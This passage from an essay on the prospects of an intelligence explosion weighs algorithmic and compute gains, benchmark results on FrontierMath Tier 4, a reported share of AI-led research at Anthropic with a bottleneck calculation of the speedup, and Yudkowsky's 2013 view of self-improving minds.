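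Compute also doesn't explain the whole rise, because algorithms improved at the same time. Estimates of how fast they improve vary widely. If the same result needed a third as much computing each year as the year before, the effective resources behind the best models would have grown fifteenfold a year instead of fivefold, and each tenfold increase would have brought about 12 points instead of 20. Ignoring better algorithms would then overstate the returns to hardware. It is similarly hard to separate the effects of better neural software from those of larger brains, but AI researchers can at least train an old design on new hardware and see how it does.

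### Past the human level

One thing that AI can already test is whether there is a hardness limit close to the level of human experts. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch publishes, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems from many fields. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5 percent of it. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. (The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected many of the problems and dropped some in between.)

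Very few mathematicians could solve problems in so many fields, so any limit is above the level of a typical expert in this kind of mathematics. But people already know the answers to these problems and can check them. A test on which the best model gets nearly everything right also can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds the test, or how much harder each improvement was to get than the one before.

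For an intelligence explosion, the important question is whether AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if we take the number at face value, a share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. Suppose that Claude's 26 percent used to take 26 percent of the time, that it now takes no time at all, and that the rest takes as long as before. Research would then go

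1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. This is Thorstad's bottleneck again, and it also shows how quickly things could change if the share kept rising. At 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast.

There is less evidence from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers is a small sample, and newer models may do better. For now, it seems machines can take over much of the work of research before they can be trusted with the judgement it needs.

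In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into very fast growth. Between the two he saw only a narrow border, where a mind would make slow but steady progress. Current AI doesn't quite match his expectation, since it seems to be somewhere in that border, contributing to its own improvement but still needing people. He also thought that any mind in the border would be moving steadily towards the breakthrough. Whether that happens depends on the pass mark for AI research, which nobody has measured well.
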